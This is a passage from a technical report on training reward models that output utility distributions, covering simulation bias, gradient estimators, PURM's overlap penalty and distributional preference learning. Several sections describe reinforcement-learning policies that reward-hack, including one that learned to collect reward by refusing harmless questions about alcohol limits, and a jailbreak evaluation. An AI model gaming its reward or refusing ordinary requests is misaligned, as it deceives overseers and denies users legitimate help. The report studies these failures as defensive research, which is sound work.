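With one fresh draw per comparison, the spread shrinks to zero. The objective for a comparison is then the average of $h(D)$, where $D$ is the drawn difference in utility and $h$ is $\log\sigma(D)$ if A won and $\log\sigma(-D)$ if B won. Both functions are concave because their slopes, $1-\sigma(D)$ and $-\sigma(D)$, fall as $D$ rises.

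Write $D = \mu + sX$, where $X$ has mean zero and any shape, and $s$ scales the spread. Differentiating the expected objective with respect to $s$ gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}E[h(\mu+sX)] = E\big[X\,h'(\mu+sX)\big] = E\big[X\,\big(h'(\mu+sX)-h'(\mu)\big)\big].$$

The second step subtracts $h'(\mu)E[X]$, which is zero. The inner bracket and $X$ have opposite signs, so their product is never positive. The expected objective therefore falls as $s$ grows, whichever item won, so the best spread is zero for any given means.

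When the spreads are zero, the objective is the ordinary Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. A developer who trains a model with means and spreads on one draw per comparison will therefore end up with a Bradley-Terry model that took extra computation to train. The spreads would vanish even if people disagreed strongly, so their vanishing is not evidence that people agree about every answer.

### How fast the number of draws must grow

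An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true value as the number of comparisons $N$ grows. Maximum simulated likelihood is generally not consistent when the number of draws $R$ is fixed, because adding comparisons does not reduce the simulation bias. Woerman explains in *Week 11*, lecture slides on simulation-based estimation, that more draws reduce simulation bias and a larger sample reduces simulation noise.

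If $R$ grows with $N$, however slowly, the bias goes to zero and the estimator is consistent under the usual conditions. Equivalence with exact maximum likelihood requires faster growth of $R$. The bias shrinks like $1/R$ and the ordinary standard error like $1/\sqrt N$, so their ratio is proportional to $\sqrt N/R$. When $R$ grows faster than $\sqrt N$, the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error, and the two estimators have the same distribution in large samples.

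In the example with two reference items, the approximate figures for A's variance are:

| Comparisons | Draws per comparison | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | −0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −0.005 | 0.02 |

A hundred draws are ample for 10,000 comparisons but too few for a million. The square-root rule describes only how the number of draws should grow with $N$, so it doesn't justify using exactly $\sqrt N$ draws. The number needed for a given data set depends on $V$, on how small the probabilities are, and on how much information the data contain about the spread.

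Measured biases don't always follow this theory. In *Biases in the Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of the Mixed Logit Model*, Jumamyradov, Munkin and colleagues (2024) simulated choices from known parameters and tried to recover those parameters. A mixed logit model averages logistic choice probabilities over random tastes or other random parts of utility. They fitted one with correlated normal components, using 250, 500 and 1,000 Halton draws. Some estimated marginal effects, which measure how much the choice probability changes with an option's attribute, were off by as much as 12 per cent. The biases were worse when the true variance was small and the correlation was large, and adding draws barely helped.

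In one specification with a true variance of 0.5, Jumamyradov and colleagues report estimates of 0.569, 0.662 and 0.566 for the three numbers of draws, with standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04. The logarithm bias would make the estimates too small, and quadrupling the draws should remove at least three quarters of it. These estimates are too large and show no such improvement, so another source of error must be larger. Even exact maximum likelihood can give a biased estimate of a variance that the data only weakly determine. A referee also objected, in the published review, that the lack of improvement conflicts with earlier studies.

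The earlier *Biases in Maximum Simulated Likelihood Estimation of Bivariate Models* (Jumamyradov and Munkin, 2022) isolates the effect of simulation better because it uses a bivariate normal model whose exact likelihood is available for comparison. Simulation still biased the estimated correlation, and the biases were largest when the true variances were small.

### Three forms of the gradient

Most optimisers need the gradient of the objective as well as its value. One way to get it is to write each utility as a smooth function of the parameters and a random number that does not depend on them, such as $a = \mu_A + s_A z_A$ with $z_A$ standard normal. This is called reparameterising the draw. Differentiating $\sigma(a-b)$ then gives

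$$\frac{\partial \sigma(D)}{\partial \mu_A} = \sigma'(D), \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma(D)}{\partial s_A} = \sigma'(D)\,z_A.$$

The averages of these quantities are unbiased estimates of the gradient of $P$. With 34 draws, we can estimate the derivative with respect to A's mean to within about 10 per cent (see the earlier table of smoothing scales).

The score-function form leaves the draw alone and differentiates the density it came from:

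$$\nabla P = E\big[\sigma(D)\,\nabla \log f(a,b)\big],$$

where $f$ is the joint density of the two utilities. For A's mean, one draw contributes $\sigma(a-b)(a-\mu_A)/s_A^2$. This works even when the recorded number is a win or a loss, or when the draw is discrete, as with sampled text. It is also much noisier. The same 10 per cent accuracy takes about 1,200 draws. Subtracting a constant close to $P$ from $\sigma(D)$ leaves the expectation unchanged, because $\nabla\log f$ averages to zero, and cuts the requirement to about 240.

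Both forms estimate the gradient of $P$, but the log-likelihood needs $\nabla P/P$. Dividing one average by the other gives the ratio form, which is the exact gradient of the simulated log-likelihood. With reparameterised draws, it is

$$\nabla\log\hat P = \sum_{r=1}^R w_r\,\nabla\log\sigma(D_r), \qquad w_r = \frac{\sigma(D_r)}{\sum_q \sigma(D_q)}.$$

Draws that make the recorded choice more likely get more weight. If B won, $\sigma(-D_r)$ replaces $\sigma(D_r)$. Among the five draws from the start of the report, the one with B ahead by 1.0 then gets 44 per cent of the weight, and the one with A ahead by 2.8 gets under 4 per cent.

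With a single draw, the weight is always 1, however improbable the choice is under that draw. The table compares the exact gradient for A and B with the expected value of the one-draw estimate.

| Parameter | Choice | Exact gradient | Expected with one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | A | 0.217 | 0.352 |
| Mean difference | B | −0.399 | −0.648 |
| Variance of the difference | A | −0.016 | −0.070 |
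| Variance of the difference | B | 0.030 | −0.070 |

For the mean difference, both one-draw gradients are too large, but they still cancel when A wins 64.8 per cent of the time. For the variance, the exact gradient is positive after an upset because a wider density would have made B's win less surprising. The one-draw gradient is negative even after an upset, so every comparison pushes the variance down.

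Using separate draws for the numerator and the denominator doesn't cure the bias, because the average of $1/\hat P$ is larger than $1/P$.

### Fixed and fresh draws

Economists usually fit with fixed draws so that a standard optimiser can converge, but the parameters can then overfit those particular draws. Bastin and Cirillo (2010), in *Reducing simulation bias in mixed logit model estimation*, call this optimisation bias. The maximum of a noisy objective is on average higher than the maximum of the expected objective, so this error has the opposite sign to the logarithm bias. The two errors may cancel by chance, but there is no way to tell when they do.

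The danger is greatest for a model with many free parameters. Suppose an answer appears in only one comparison, which it won, and its single fixed draw lies above its mean. Widening its spread raises the drawn utility, so the objective keeps increasing and the fitted spread grows without limit. If the draw were below the mean, the fitted spread would shrink to zero instead.

Fresh draws at every step prevent this. They suit neural networks, whose training already uses a random batch of comparisons at each step. Small step sizes average out the extra noise, but the procedure still converges towards a maximum of the expected simulated objective. That objective contains the full logarithm bias for the chosen $R$, which increasing $R$ reduces but taking more steps does not.

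### More draws, or less variable ones

The bias is proportional to the variance of $\hat P$, so reducing that variance also reduces the bias. For B's win, two independent draws give a leading bias of about 0.18, while one antithetic pair gives about 0.02. *Estimation of the Mixed Logit Likelihood Function by Randomized Quasi-Monte Carlo* (2010) reports that randomised quasi-random points reduce both the variance and the bias. For a single comparison with normal utilities, the trapezoidal rule eliminates the bias.

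More draws also add little compute in a reward model if the network outputs a mean and a spread, because the network still runs only once per answer.

A practical check for simulation bias is to refit the model with several times as many draws and see whether the estimated spreads grow. *Some Practical Issues in Maximum Simulated Likelihood* develops a formal test of whether there are enough draws to make the bias negligible.

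### Correcting the logarithm

Since the leading bias has a formula, we can estimate it from the same draws and add it back:

$$\log\hat P + \frac{\hat V}{2\hat P^2R},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the recorded numbers. For the five draws and a win for A, the correction is 0.014 and moves the log-probability from −0.401 to −0.387. The true value is −0.434, so here it makes the estimate worse. The correction removes an average error and cannot repair an unlucky set of draws. It also needs at least two draws, and it remains slightly biased because it is itself a nonlinear function of estimates.

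Bastin and Cirillo tested the correction on simulated choices among five options, with normally distributed tastes for five attributes. They used 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 draws, and fitted each combination ten times. They treated estimates from 10,000 draws as the true values. For single choices, the uncorrected bias, combined over all coefficients, ranged from 0.018 with 2,000 people and 2,000 draws to 0.297 with 4,000 people and 500 draws. The correction removed between 50 and about 90 per cent of this bias and required almost no extra computation.

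The correction worked less well when each person made ten choices. It usually reduced the bias by between 15 and 60 per cent, but with 1,000 people and 500 draws it increased the bias by about 10 per cent, which Bastin and Cirillo attribute to optimisation bias. The probability of ten choices together is much smaller than that of one, so its estimate has a larger relative error and an approximation based on the leading term is less reliable.

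### Replacing the logarithm

Lee and Song (2012), in *Simulated MLE for Discrete Choices using Transformed Simulated Frequencies*, replace the logarithm with a function designed for counts. The modeller simulates a choice $R$ times and counts the $m$ simulations that match the recorded choice. For two items, their formula simplifies to

$$T(m) = -\left(\frac{1}{m+1} + \frac{1}{m+2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{R-1}\right),$$

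with $T = 0$ when $m$ is $R-1$ or $R$. The value is finite even when no simulation matches, so a rare choice cannot make the log-likelihood minus infinity.

The case $R = 2$ shows why it works. $T$ is −1 if neither simulated choice matches and 0 otherwise, so its average is $-(1-P)^2$ for a recorded win by A and $-P^2$ for a win by B. If A's true win rate is $p$, the expected objective is

$$-p(1-P)^2 - (1-p)P^2,$$

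which is largest at $P = p$. This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, with its sign reversed. With more draws, the expected value of $T$ approaches $\log P$, but the maximum is in the right place for every $R$ from 2 upwards. Lee and Song prove this for any number of options and need only a model that can simulate choices.

The objective is a step function, so ordinary gradient methods fail. With $R$ fixed, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of observations instead of the square root, so halving it takes eight times as much data. Lee and Song's estimator matches the efficiency of exact maximum likelihood only if $R$ grows faster than $\sqrt N$, as the ordinary method also requires. In their simulations of schooling decisions, the transformed counts mostly outperformed both raw and smoothed counts, especially with few draws and large samples.

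When the response noise is logistic, the two-draw version has a smooth counterpart. Let $y$ be 1 if A won and 0 otherwise, and take two independent draws of the utility difference. The product

$$\big(y-\sigma(D_1)\big)\big(y-\sigma(D_2)\big)$$

has expectation $(y-P)^2$, and reparameterised draws give an unbiased gradient. Minimising it removes the logarithm bias with only two draws. The Brier score gives less weight than the log-likelihood to comparisons with probabilities near 0 or 1, however, so it uses the information in them less efficiently.

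### Simulated moments and scores

McFadden's method of simulated moments avoids the logarithm by working with prediction errors. It chooses parameters that satisfy

$$\sum_n \big(y_n - \hat P_n\big)\,z_n = 0,$$

where $z_n$ is an instrument, a quantity computed without using the outcome or the draws in $\hat P_n$. The estimate enters linearly, so its errors average out over many comparisons, and the method is consistent with even one draw per comparison. In the example with two reference items, one equation for each reference is enough. The predicted win rate against each must equal the observed one, and together the two rates determine A's mean and variance.

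Simulation still adds noise. With logistic noise and $R$ draws, the prediction error for A and B has a variance of $0.228 + 0.088/R$, so one draw increases the variance by 38 per cent and ten draws increase it by 4 per cent. Choosing the instruments is harder. The most efficient ones are the derivatives of $P$ divided by $P(1-P)$, which also need simulation, and poor substitutes make the estimates less precise for the same amount of data.

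The method of simulated scores uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, called the score, as the moment condition. Hajivassiliou and Ruud describe it as a combination of simulated likelihood and simulated moments. It depends on the identity

$$\nabla \log P = E\big[\nabla\log f(a,b)\;\big|\;\text{the recorded choice}\big].$$

An accept-reject simulator draws the utilities and any response noise, checks which item wins, and repeats until the winner matches the recorded one. Averaging $\nabla\log f$ over accepted draws gives an unbiased estimate of the score. A choice with probability 0.001 takes 1,000 attempts on average, but such choices are rare if the model is right. For two items, the expected number of attempts per comparison is $P\cdot\frac1P + (1-P)\cdot\frac1{1-P}$, which is 2 for any $P$.

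With fixed draws, the accept-reject estimate of the score jumps as the parameters change, a problem it shares with the rejection methods that Stern advises against. Stochastic gradient training with fresh draws could use this estimator, because it needs only an unbiased gradient estimate at the current parameters. The main drawback there is high variance, since $\nabla\log f$ grows large when a spread is small.

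### Monte Carlo EM

Expectation-maximisation (EM) treats the utilities as missing data. It alternates between finding their distribution given the recorded choices and re-estimating the parameters as if the utilities had been observed. The Monte Carlo version represents this distribution with draws and averages the logarithm of the utility density over them, so it never takes the logarithm of an estimated probability.

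For A and B without response noise, the variances stay fixed at 2 each and both means start at 0. A's expected utility is 0.80 when it wins and −0.80 when it loses. If A wins 69.1 per cent of the time, its average is 0.31 and B's is −0.31. These averages become the new means, which differ by 0.61. The difference rises to 0.84 and then 0.93 in the next two rounds, and converges to the correct value of 1.

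For rankings these expectations have no simple formula. Azari Soufiani and colleagues estimate them with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed:

1. For each person, start with utilities in the order of the person's ranking.
2. Pick a position in the ranking at random. Redraw that item's utility from its current density, restricted to values between the utilities of the items ranked just above and just below it.
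3. Repeat many times, keeping only a fraction of the results because successive samples are correlated. Average the utilities for each item.
4. Average these results over people to get each item's new mean, then return to step 1.

Step 4 applies to normal utilities with fixed variances. Averaging several samples from the restricted density in step 2 reduces noise. With $n$ people and $K$ independent samples per person, the simulation variance of a new mean is at most the largest utility variance divided by $nK$. This noise remains unless the number of samples grows with the iterations, but it doesn't push the spreads towards zero.

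On simulated rankings of five or ten items, three rounds with 4,000 samples were usually enough to recover the order. One real data set had 280 ballots ranking some of 15 election candidates, with unlisted candidates placed below the listed ones. The orders fitted to random halves of the ballots had an average Kendall correlation of just over 0.4 with the order fitted to all 280. Kendall correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and 0.4 means that about 70 per cent of candidate pairs are in the same order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues call this a fair estimate, though the orders still differ considerably.

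They compared normal utilities with the Plackett-Luce model on these ballots and on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. In each test, they fitted both models to a small random sample and evaluated them on 100 other rankings. Positive numbers in the table favour normal utilities, and standard deviations are in brackets.

| Data | Rankings used for fitting | Gain in log-likelihood | Gain on 100 other rankings |
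|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 8.8 (4.2) | −56.1 (89.5) |
| Sushi | 50 | 22.6 (6.3) | 40.1 (5.1) |
| Election | 10 | 9.4 (10.6) | 91.3 (103.8) |
| Election | 50 | 44.8 (15.8) | 87.4 (30.5) |

The normal model had a separate variance for each item, which Plackett-Luce lacks, so its gains may come more from the extra variances than from the normal shape. Fitting the variances also means that the theorem ruling out inferior local maxima no longer applies, because it requires them to be fixed.

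A hundred rounds of the algorithm took 13.3 seconds per voter on a desktop computer of the time, so 5,000 voters would have taken more than 18 hours. But the samples for different voters are independent and can be drawn in parallel.

*Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) extends the method to utilities that depend on attributes of the item and the person, such as a sushi's price and the diner's age. The new parameters cannot be estimated by simple averaging, so the second half of each round takes Newton steps that only need to improve the fit. The same samples also give an estimate of the parameters' uncertainty. A similar scheme could train a reward model by sampling utilities that agree with the recorded choices, then training the network for a few steps to predict them.

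## Training a reward model that outputs a distribution

A reward model needs only one extra output to give each answer a utility density instead of a single score. Sun and colleagues built one such model, the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), from an 8-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on ordinary comparisons with one label per pair, then used its densities to adjust the rewards that another language model received during reinforcement learning.

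### One training step

Suppose somebody preferred answer A to answer B.

1. Run the network once on each answer together with its prompt. One output layer, or head, gives the mean of the answer's utility, and a second head gives the logarithm of its standard deviation. Any number is a valid logarithm, so the spread is always positive.
2. Compute the mean $\mu = \mu_A - \mu_B$ and the standard deviation $s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$ of the difference in utility.
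3. Draw standard normal numbers $\varepsilon_1, \ldots, \varepsilon_R$ and turn each into a difference $\mu + s\,\varepsilon_r$.
4. Average the logistic curve over these differences and take the negative logarithm:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sigma(\mu + s\,\varepsilon_r)\right).$$

5. Differentiate the loss with respect to all the network's parameters and take a small step downhill. The draws are reparameterised, so the gradient reaches both heads.

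In the running example, the random numbers 0.9, −1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3 produce the five differences from the start of the report. The average probability of preferring A is 0.67, so the loss is 0.40. The gradient pushes A's mean up and B's mean down with strength 0.25, and pushes both log standard deviations down with strength 0.06. If the person had picked B, the same draws would give a loss of 1.11. The gradient would then push the means the other way with strength 0.51 and both log standard deviations up with strength 0.11.

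Sun and colleagues explain this behaviour by the shape of the logistic curve. The curve bends downwards above zero, so when the model predicts the choice correctly, a narrower density raises the probability of that choice. It bends upwards below zero, so when the prediction is wrong, a wider density raises the probability of the choice that was actually made. For a pair whose means are already right, the two effects cancel when the answer with the lower mean wins as often as the model predicts. A single comparison always moves both spreads in the same direction, so the network can learn which answer is more uncertain only from other comparisons involving similar answers.

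Sun and colleagues' training objective contains the logistic-normal integral, which they estimate by sampling, although they call the objective "closed-form". They don't give the number of draws $R$ in their description of the loss or in their experimental settings. Too few draws bias the spreads downwards, all the way to zero with one fresh draw per comparison. Anyone reproducing the method therefore has to choose $R$ carefully or replace sampling with the trapezoidal rule.

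### Overlap as a penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Another term in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point. With enough training, the policy tends to find answers that score well without being good, a problem called *reward hacking*. Sun and colleagues try to prevent this by lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain.

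The obvious measure of uncertainty is the spread. Sun and colleagues object that a large spread is harmless if the answer's mean is far from everyone else's, because the ranking is then still clear. They measure instead how much two utility densities overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It is the integral of the square root of the product of the two densities, and for normal densities it has an exact formula:

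$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}{4(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}\right).$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical densities and almost 0 for densities that barely overlap. For A and B, the spreads are equal, so the square root is 1 and the coefficient is $e^{-1/16}$, or 0.94. It would fall to 0.37 if their means were 4 apart, or to 0.14 if the means stayed 1 apart and each spread shrank to 0.25.

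An answer's uncertainty $u$ is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other answers. During reinforcement learning, the program stores the mean $\mu$ and spread of the distribution for each answer the policy writes, keeping only the latest million. It starts computing $u$ once it has stored about 100 answers. The policy then receives the reward $\mu - \lambda u$, with $\lambda = 10$ in the main experiment.

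This penalty does not always do what its name suggests. Suppose the stored answers all have a spread of 1 and their means are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the penalised reward of a new answer.

| Mean of the new answer | Reward if its spread is 1 | Reward if its spread is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −6.6 | −9.1 |
| 0 | −7.1 | −7.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | −1.1 |

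Among high-scoring answers, the penalty works as intended, and the more uncertain answer loses 2.5 points. For an average answer, tripling the spread has no effect, because a very wide density also overlaps less with narrow ones. An answer with a low mean and a small spread gets a slightly higher reward than an average one, because few stored answers resemble it. Whether this reversal happens in practice depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the differences between the learned means.

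The penalty is also smallest for answers with exceptionally high means. These include the best answers the policy can write, but the reward model's output for a hacked answer would look the same unless its spread were large. The method's success therefore depends on the network predicting wide densities for the answers that exploit it.

### Accuracy and sensitivity to noise

Sun and colleagues trained PURM and several alternatives for 2,000 steps on four public preference data sets, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. PURM ranked 84.2 per cent of the pairs correctly and a Bradley-Terry model 82.9 per cent. An ensemble that averages the scores of five separately trained Bradley-Terry models did best, at 84.8 per cent, but it needs five times as much computation to train and run. The average loss per pair followed the same order,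 at 0.468 for PURM, 0.492 for Bradley-Terry and 0.466 for the ensemble.

PURM beat Bradley-Terry in all four parts of the benchmark, by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. In the part with deliberately difficult chat questions, though, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. With normal utilities, the preference probability exceeds one half exactly when the first mean is higher, so accuracy depends only on the means. Learning a spread can therefore improve the ranking only indirectly, by changing how surprising labels shift the means during training.

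Sun and colleagues tested the uncertainty measure by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs. PURM's average overlap rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. Overlap was also higher on five unfamiliar, specialised data sets covering mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat data. Two kinds of ensemble showed neither pattern clearly.

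Both patterns could appear even if the spreads never changed. When half the labels are reversed, they contain no information, so a Bradley-Terry model would score all answers about equally, and densities of fixed width around those scores would have an overlap close to 1. Scores for unfamiliar answers may bunch together in the same way. For the ensembles, Sun and colleagues measured uncertainty differently, using the standard deviation of five models' scores and the variance that a single model's heads output directly, so the experiment changes the model and the measure together. Computing the overlap for Bradley-Terry scores with one fixed spread would show how much the learned spreads contribute.

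The training loss gives another reason to doubt that the spreads respond to unfamiliar material. Maximum likelihood widens a density when training labels contradict its predictions, but nothing in the loss widens it for answers unlike any in the training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) accordingly lists PURM among the methods that capture noise in the labels.

### Reinforcement learning with PURM

The main experiment used each reward model to train the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how far the policy changes in one step. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a data set of conversations published by Anthropic. At intervals, the policy answered test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each policy's highest win rate.

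| Reward model | Peak win rate (%) | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 14.6 | |
| Bradley-Terry | 49.1 | 640 |
| Bradley-Terry with augmented data | 49.2 | 576 |
| Five models, mean score | 47.0 | 896 |
| Five models, lowest score | 50.3 | 896 |
| Five models, mean minus a variance penalty | 47.8 | 896 |
| One model with several heads | 40.7 | 832 |
| PURM | 54.7 | 960 |

Sun and colleagues give two examples of how the policy trained with Bradley-Terry deteriorated after its peak. When asked how much alcohol one can drink per day, it lectured the user that the question was inappropriate, while the policy trained with PURM gave guidance on limits. The Bradley-Terry policy responded similarly to a question about getting clothes for free. These are only two chosen examples, but they suggest that the policy had learned to collect reward by refusing anything that sounded risky.

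The gain came from the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy received only PURM's mean reward and performed about the same as with Bradley-Terry. With $\lambda = 50$, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues also tried using the spread as the penalty, and sampling a reward from the density instead of using its mean, but both did worse than the overlap penalty.

PURM's lead of 5.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry is sizeable, but it is hard to know how much of it would remain if the experiment were repeated. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that repeating the runs would have been too expensive. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed, and averaging over more test prompts does not reduce that variation. The three ways of combining the same five models differ by up to 3.3 points, so moderate gaps in this table may mean little.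 Each entry is also the best point on a fluctuating curve, and PURM had an additional setting to tune, $\lambda$.

The step numbers are all multiples of 64, which suggests that the evaluations were 64 steps apart. If so, the step numbers for the peaks are approximate, and PURM peaked only one evaluation later than the five-model ensembles.

The judge is another limitation. GPT-4o-mini received the two answers in random order, which removes any advantage from position. Its instructions listed conciseness among the criteria but also told it not to mark down long answers, so it might not have penalized a policy that learned to pad its answers. The experiment did not include human judges, and a policy could learn to score well with one language model without becoming more useful to people. The policy was also smaller than the reward model training it, and a larger policy might find weaknesses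 in the reward model that a 3-billion-parameter one cannot.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had already used two heads like PURM's, with a simpler loss, in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They wanted to expose disagreement caused by *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the person's identity, their mood, or the criterion they were told to apply.

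"Distributional Preference Learning" proves that hidden context changes what an ordinary reward model learns. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same distribution of noise to every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others.

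Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 1.2 units, but an answer that does so loses 80 per cent of its comparisons with one that doesn't, so Bradley-Terry gives it a lower score.

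Their remedy is to learn a density for each answer, in one of two forms. The normal version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, as PURM does, but has no response noise. Its loss is the negative logarithm of a single value of $\Phi$, so training needs no draws. The categorical version fixes a list of evenly spaced utilities $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ and outputs a probability for each. The preference probability is then a sum over all pairs of values, with ties counting half:

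$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{i>j} p_A(u_i)\,p_B(u_j) + \tfrac12\sum_i p_A(u_i)\,p_B(u_i).$$

For example, suppose the possible utilities are 0, 1 and 2. Answer A has probabilities 0.2, 0 and 0.8, because it delights most readers and annoys the rest. Answer B has probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The sum gives A a 0.77 chance of winning. This version can represent a split audience, which a normal density cannot.

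| Model | Output for each answer | Response noise | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURM | Mean and log standard deviation | Logistic | Average over draws |
| Normal version | Mean and standard deviation | None | One value of $\Phi$ |
| Categorical version | Probabilities of $n$ fixed utilities | None | Exact sum |

Learning a density does not by itself correct the ranking. In the grant example, the answer that mentions the grant wins less than half the time, so the normal version must also give it a lower mean. A wide density can only show the developer that people disagree. Both versions also treat the two utilities as independent, although the same person, with the same hidden context, judges both answers.

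Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem in which each alternative is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it is $2a$ or 0 with equal probability, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average utility is $a$ in both ranges, so 0.9 should rank far above 0.4. But 0.9 wins only half its comparisons with alternatives below 0.8, and its Borda count is 0.5, the same as 0.4's. The Bradley-Terry scores closely followed the Borda count, while the distributional models correctly gave wide densities to the alternatives above 0.8.

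For real data, they measured the influence of hidden context with a version of $r^2$. It divides the variance of the means across answers by the sum of that variance and the average variance of the densities. If A and B were the only answers, their means of 1 and 0 would have a variance of 0.25. With an average variance of 2, $r^2$ would be 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or 0.11. A low value means that most of the variation in utility comes from information missing from the model's input.

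HH-RLHF is a useful test because people labelled half of its comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, so mixing the halves hides which criterion each label reflects. The normal version gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing, since $r^2$ was lowest on the mixture, but their values differ so much on the same data that a single $r^2$ is hard to interpret without another from the same kind of model.

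### Scoring an answer by its low quantile

A developer can also use the densities to score answers cautiously, by replacing the mean with the 1 per cent quantile, the utility that an answer exceeds with probability 0.99. For a normal density, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so A in the running example scores −2.3. An answer with a mean of only 0.5 but a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.7 and would be preferred to A.

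Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this score to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt they had one safe and one harmful answer, and they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured each model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. All the models in the table were trained on the mixed labels.

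| Score | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal version, 1% quantile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical version, mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical version, 1% quantile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Both versions did worse than Bradley-Terry when scored by their means. The improvement comes from scoring by the low quantile, which penalises answers that rate well under one group of labels and badly under the other. Compared with Bradley-Terry, the cautious categorical score roughly halves the failures and lowers helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on the harmlessness labels failed on just 3.7 per cent of the prompts, but its helpfulness accuracy was 49.5 per cent, no better than chance. These figures come from scoring existing answers, and a policy trained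 on the scores might still learn to produce harmful answers that score highly.

For a normal density, the quantile score is the same kind of penalty as subtracting a multiple of the spread. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, subtracting a multiple of the spread did worse than the overlap penalty. The two results do not conflict, because one is about choosing between two given answers and the other is about a policy that searches for high rewards.

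### Evidence from other groups

Mean-and-spread models have become fairly common, and *HPSv3* (2025) uses one to score generated images. The evidence that they rank answers better than Bradley-Terry is weak. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* reports that Evan Frick's master's thesis at Berkeley, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences* (2025), found Gaussian reward models comparable to Bradley-Terry.

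*Diverging Preferences* (2024) compares a reward model that outputs means and variances with a Bradley-Terry model on two data sets with several annotators per pair. Their accuracies were nearly equal, at 66.4 and 66.3 per cent on MultiPref and 68.4 and 68.3 per cent on HelpSteer2. The distributional model was better at finding pairs on which annotators disagreed. It ranked a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than an undisputed one with probability 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for Bradley-Terry and 0.5 for guessing. This supports using the predicted distributions to flag disagreement, although 0.62 is still far from reliable.

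*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* also reports tests with a 3-billion-parameter network. After training on MultiPref, the normal model ranked 73.2 per cent of RewardBench correctly and Bradley-Terry 71.7 per cent. After training on the larger HelpSteer3 data set, Bradley-Terry was ahead, with 79.4 per cent to the normal model's 78.7. On a second benchmark, Bradley-Terry was slightly ahead with either training set.

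The same paper trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO and scored its answers with a separate, larger reward model. The policy trained against the normal model quickly deteriorated through reward hacking, as did the one trained against a Bradley-Terry model fitted to majority votes. The paper promotes a competing method, which adds coarse quality labels called anchors to make the variance meaningful, so its baselines may not have received as much tuning. But its result agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that PURM's mean alone gave no protection. These later tests did not include PURM's overlap penalty, so the evidence that the penalty delays reward hacking still comes from one set of unrepeated runs.

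## What comparisons cannot determine

With unlimited comparisons, each from a different person, we would learn the exact preference probability for every pair but nothing else. A parameter is *identifiable* if those probabilities determine it. Two models with the same preference probabilities fit the data equally well, however much we collect, even if one gives each answer a narrow utility density and the other a wide one.

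### Shifting and stretching the utilities

Adding a constant $c$ to every utility does not change which option has the higher utility, because $U_A + c > U_B + c$ exactly when $U_A > U_B$. When responses are noisy, the choice probabilities also stay the same, because the link function depends only on the difference between the utilities.

In a Thurstone model, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive factor $c$ also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because $cU_A > cU_B$ exactly when $U_A > U_B$. If we multiply the utilities of A and B by 10, their means go from 1 and 0 to 10 and 0, the standard deviation of the difference goes from 2 to 20, and the probability of preferring A is still $\Phi(10/20) = 0.69$.

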